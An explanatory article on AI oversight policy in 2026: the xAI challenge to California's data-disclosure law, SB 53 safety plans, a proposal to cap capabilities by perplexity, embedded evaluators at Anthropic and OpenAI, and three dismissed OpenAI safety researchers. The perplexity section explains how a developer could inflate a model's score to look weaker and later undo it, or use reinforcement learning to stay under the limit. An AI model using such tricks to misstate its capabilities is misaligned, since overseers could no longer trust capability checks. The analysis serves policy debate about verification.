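- **Trade secrets.** xAI said the law took its property without compensation. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that the company had relied on hypotheticals and never identified a secret of its own.
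- **Free speech.** Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. That calls for intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs a substantial interest and a rule no broader than necessary. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.
- **Vagueness.** xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset". Bernal noted that the company had used the word easily throughout its own complaint.

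xAI could have given the judge a specific secret only by revealing it, at least to the court. Courts can seal documents, so this is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, but it resembles Brazil's problem with the centrifuges at Resende. xAI argued on appeal that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for general descriptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often defends free speech against the government, took the state's side in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

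The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November and that the duty to publish was still in force. It also finds that OpenAI's summary describes its data in broad groups, such as public material and data from partners. An artist can learn little from such a summary about whether a company used a particular drawing, but it may still comply fully with a law that requires only a high-level summary.

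Neither ruling settles how courts would treat safety plans. A list of data sources states facts about a product, but a safety plan contains many judgements, and a developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is as contestable a label as "hate speech". California's best answer is that SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own thresholds and then holds them to those choices. This freedom allows vague plans, but it also helps protect the law in court. If legislators dictated more of the content, developers would have less room to game the plans, but the law would be easier to challenge.

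In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The ruling gives the state some reason to worry about requiring AI safety plans, since much of a safety plan is also an assessment of risk.

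An executive order also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. The administration persuaded developers to promise audits, but it might now sue to free them from the duty to publish safety plans.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

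To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word before seeing it. (Models actually predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) For a passage of n words,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The model's perplexity on the passage is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

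Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

Under an agreed limit, a developer would want its model to look weaker than it is, and it could easily raise the model's perplexity score to do so. It could average each of the model's predictions with a guess that gives every word in the vocabulary equal probability. The probabilities in the example would fall to just over 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the perplexity would rise to almost 8. But the model would still rank the possible words in the same order, so a user who always takes its most likely word would get the same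 answers. The developer could remove the averaging after the test, much as a bank can sell loans before a stress test and buy them back afterwards.

An inspector with the model's weights could detect this trick. Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with because it involves no deception. It can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

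Kaplan's employer and OpenAI would both be judged by whatever measure the industry adopts. Still, neither had a legal duty to publish anything, and within four days one had proposed a measure and the other had released its scores and explained how to beat them. They might have been less open if either had expected a regulator to use the published numbers to stop it from training its next model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

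Outsiders need access to the model to verify a perplexity score or most of the claims in a safety plan. After the July break-in, METR and Redwood Research had to accept tight limits on what they could study. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest developers of frontier models, gave evaluators a more permanent place inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

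| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | similar to an employee's | within a scope agreed with each group |
| Company's control over publication | no veto, but it can require narrow redactions | it can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The access is similar, but examiners work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot send them away. Even when a finding must stay secret, the regulator can make the bank raise more capital. METR cannot give Anthropic orders, so publication is its main way of putting pressure on the company, and a redaction weakens METR more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

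Delays in publishing an evaluator's findings could matter too. Waiting a month to report a weakness does little harm if OpenAI has already withdrawn the model, but if it plans to release the model the following week, the public might read the warning only after millions of people have started using it. OpenAI may have good reasons to ask for time, such as to repair a flaw that attackers could exploit, so the fairest way to judge the arrangement will be by how often it asks and for how long.

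Both arrangements are still clearly better than letting developers check themselves. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger because its staff aren't limited to a list of agreed questions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Like nursing-home inspectors, evaluators depend on tips from staff, who know which tests gave strange results. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a case that partly concerned contact with METR.

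OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and it called their conduct a "breach of trust". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

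Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests that it did not object to METR having access, though it may have signed the agreement in response to the criticism.

The dismissals could weaken verification even if they were justified. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong has good reason to tell evaluators only what a manager has approved, and the evaluators would then learn little the company did not want them to know.

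California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks when they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to deal with it, but not when they report it to outside evaluators. A researcher who is worried about a test result and wants that protection must therefore report it to management or a government official before mentioning it to METR.
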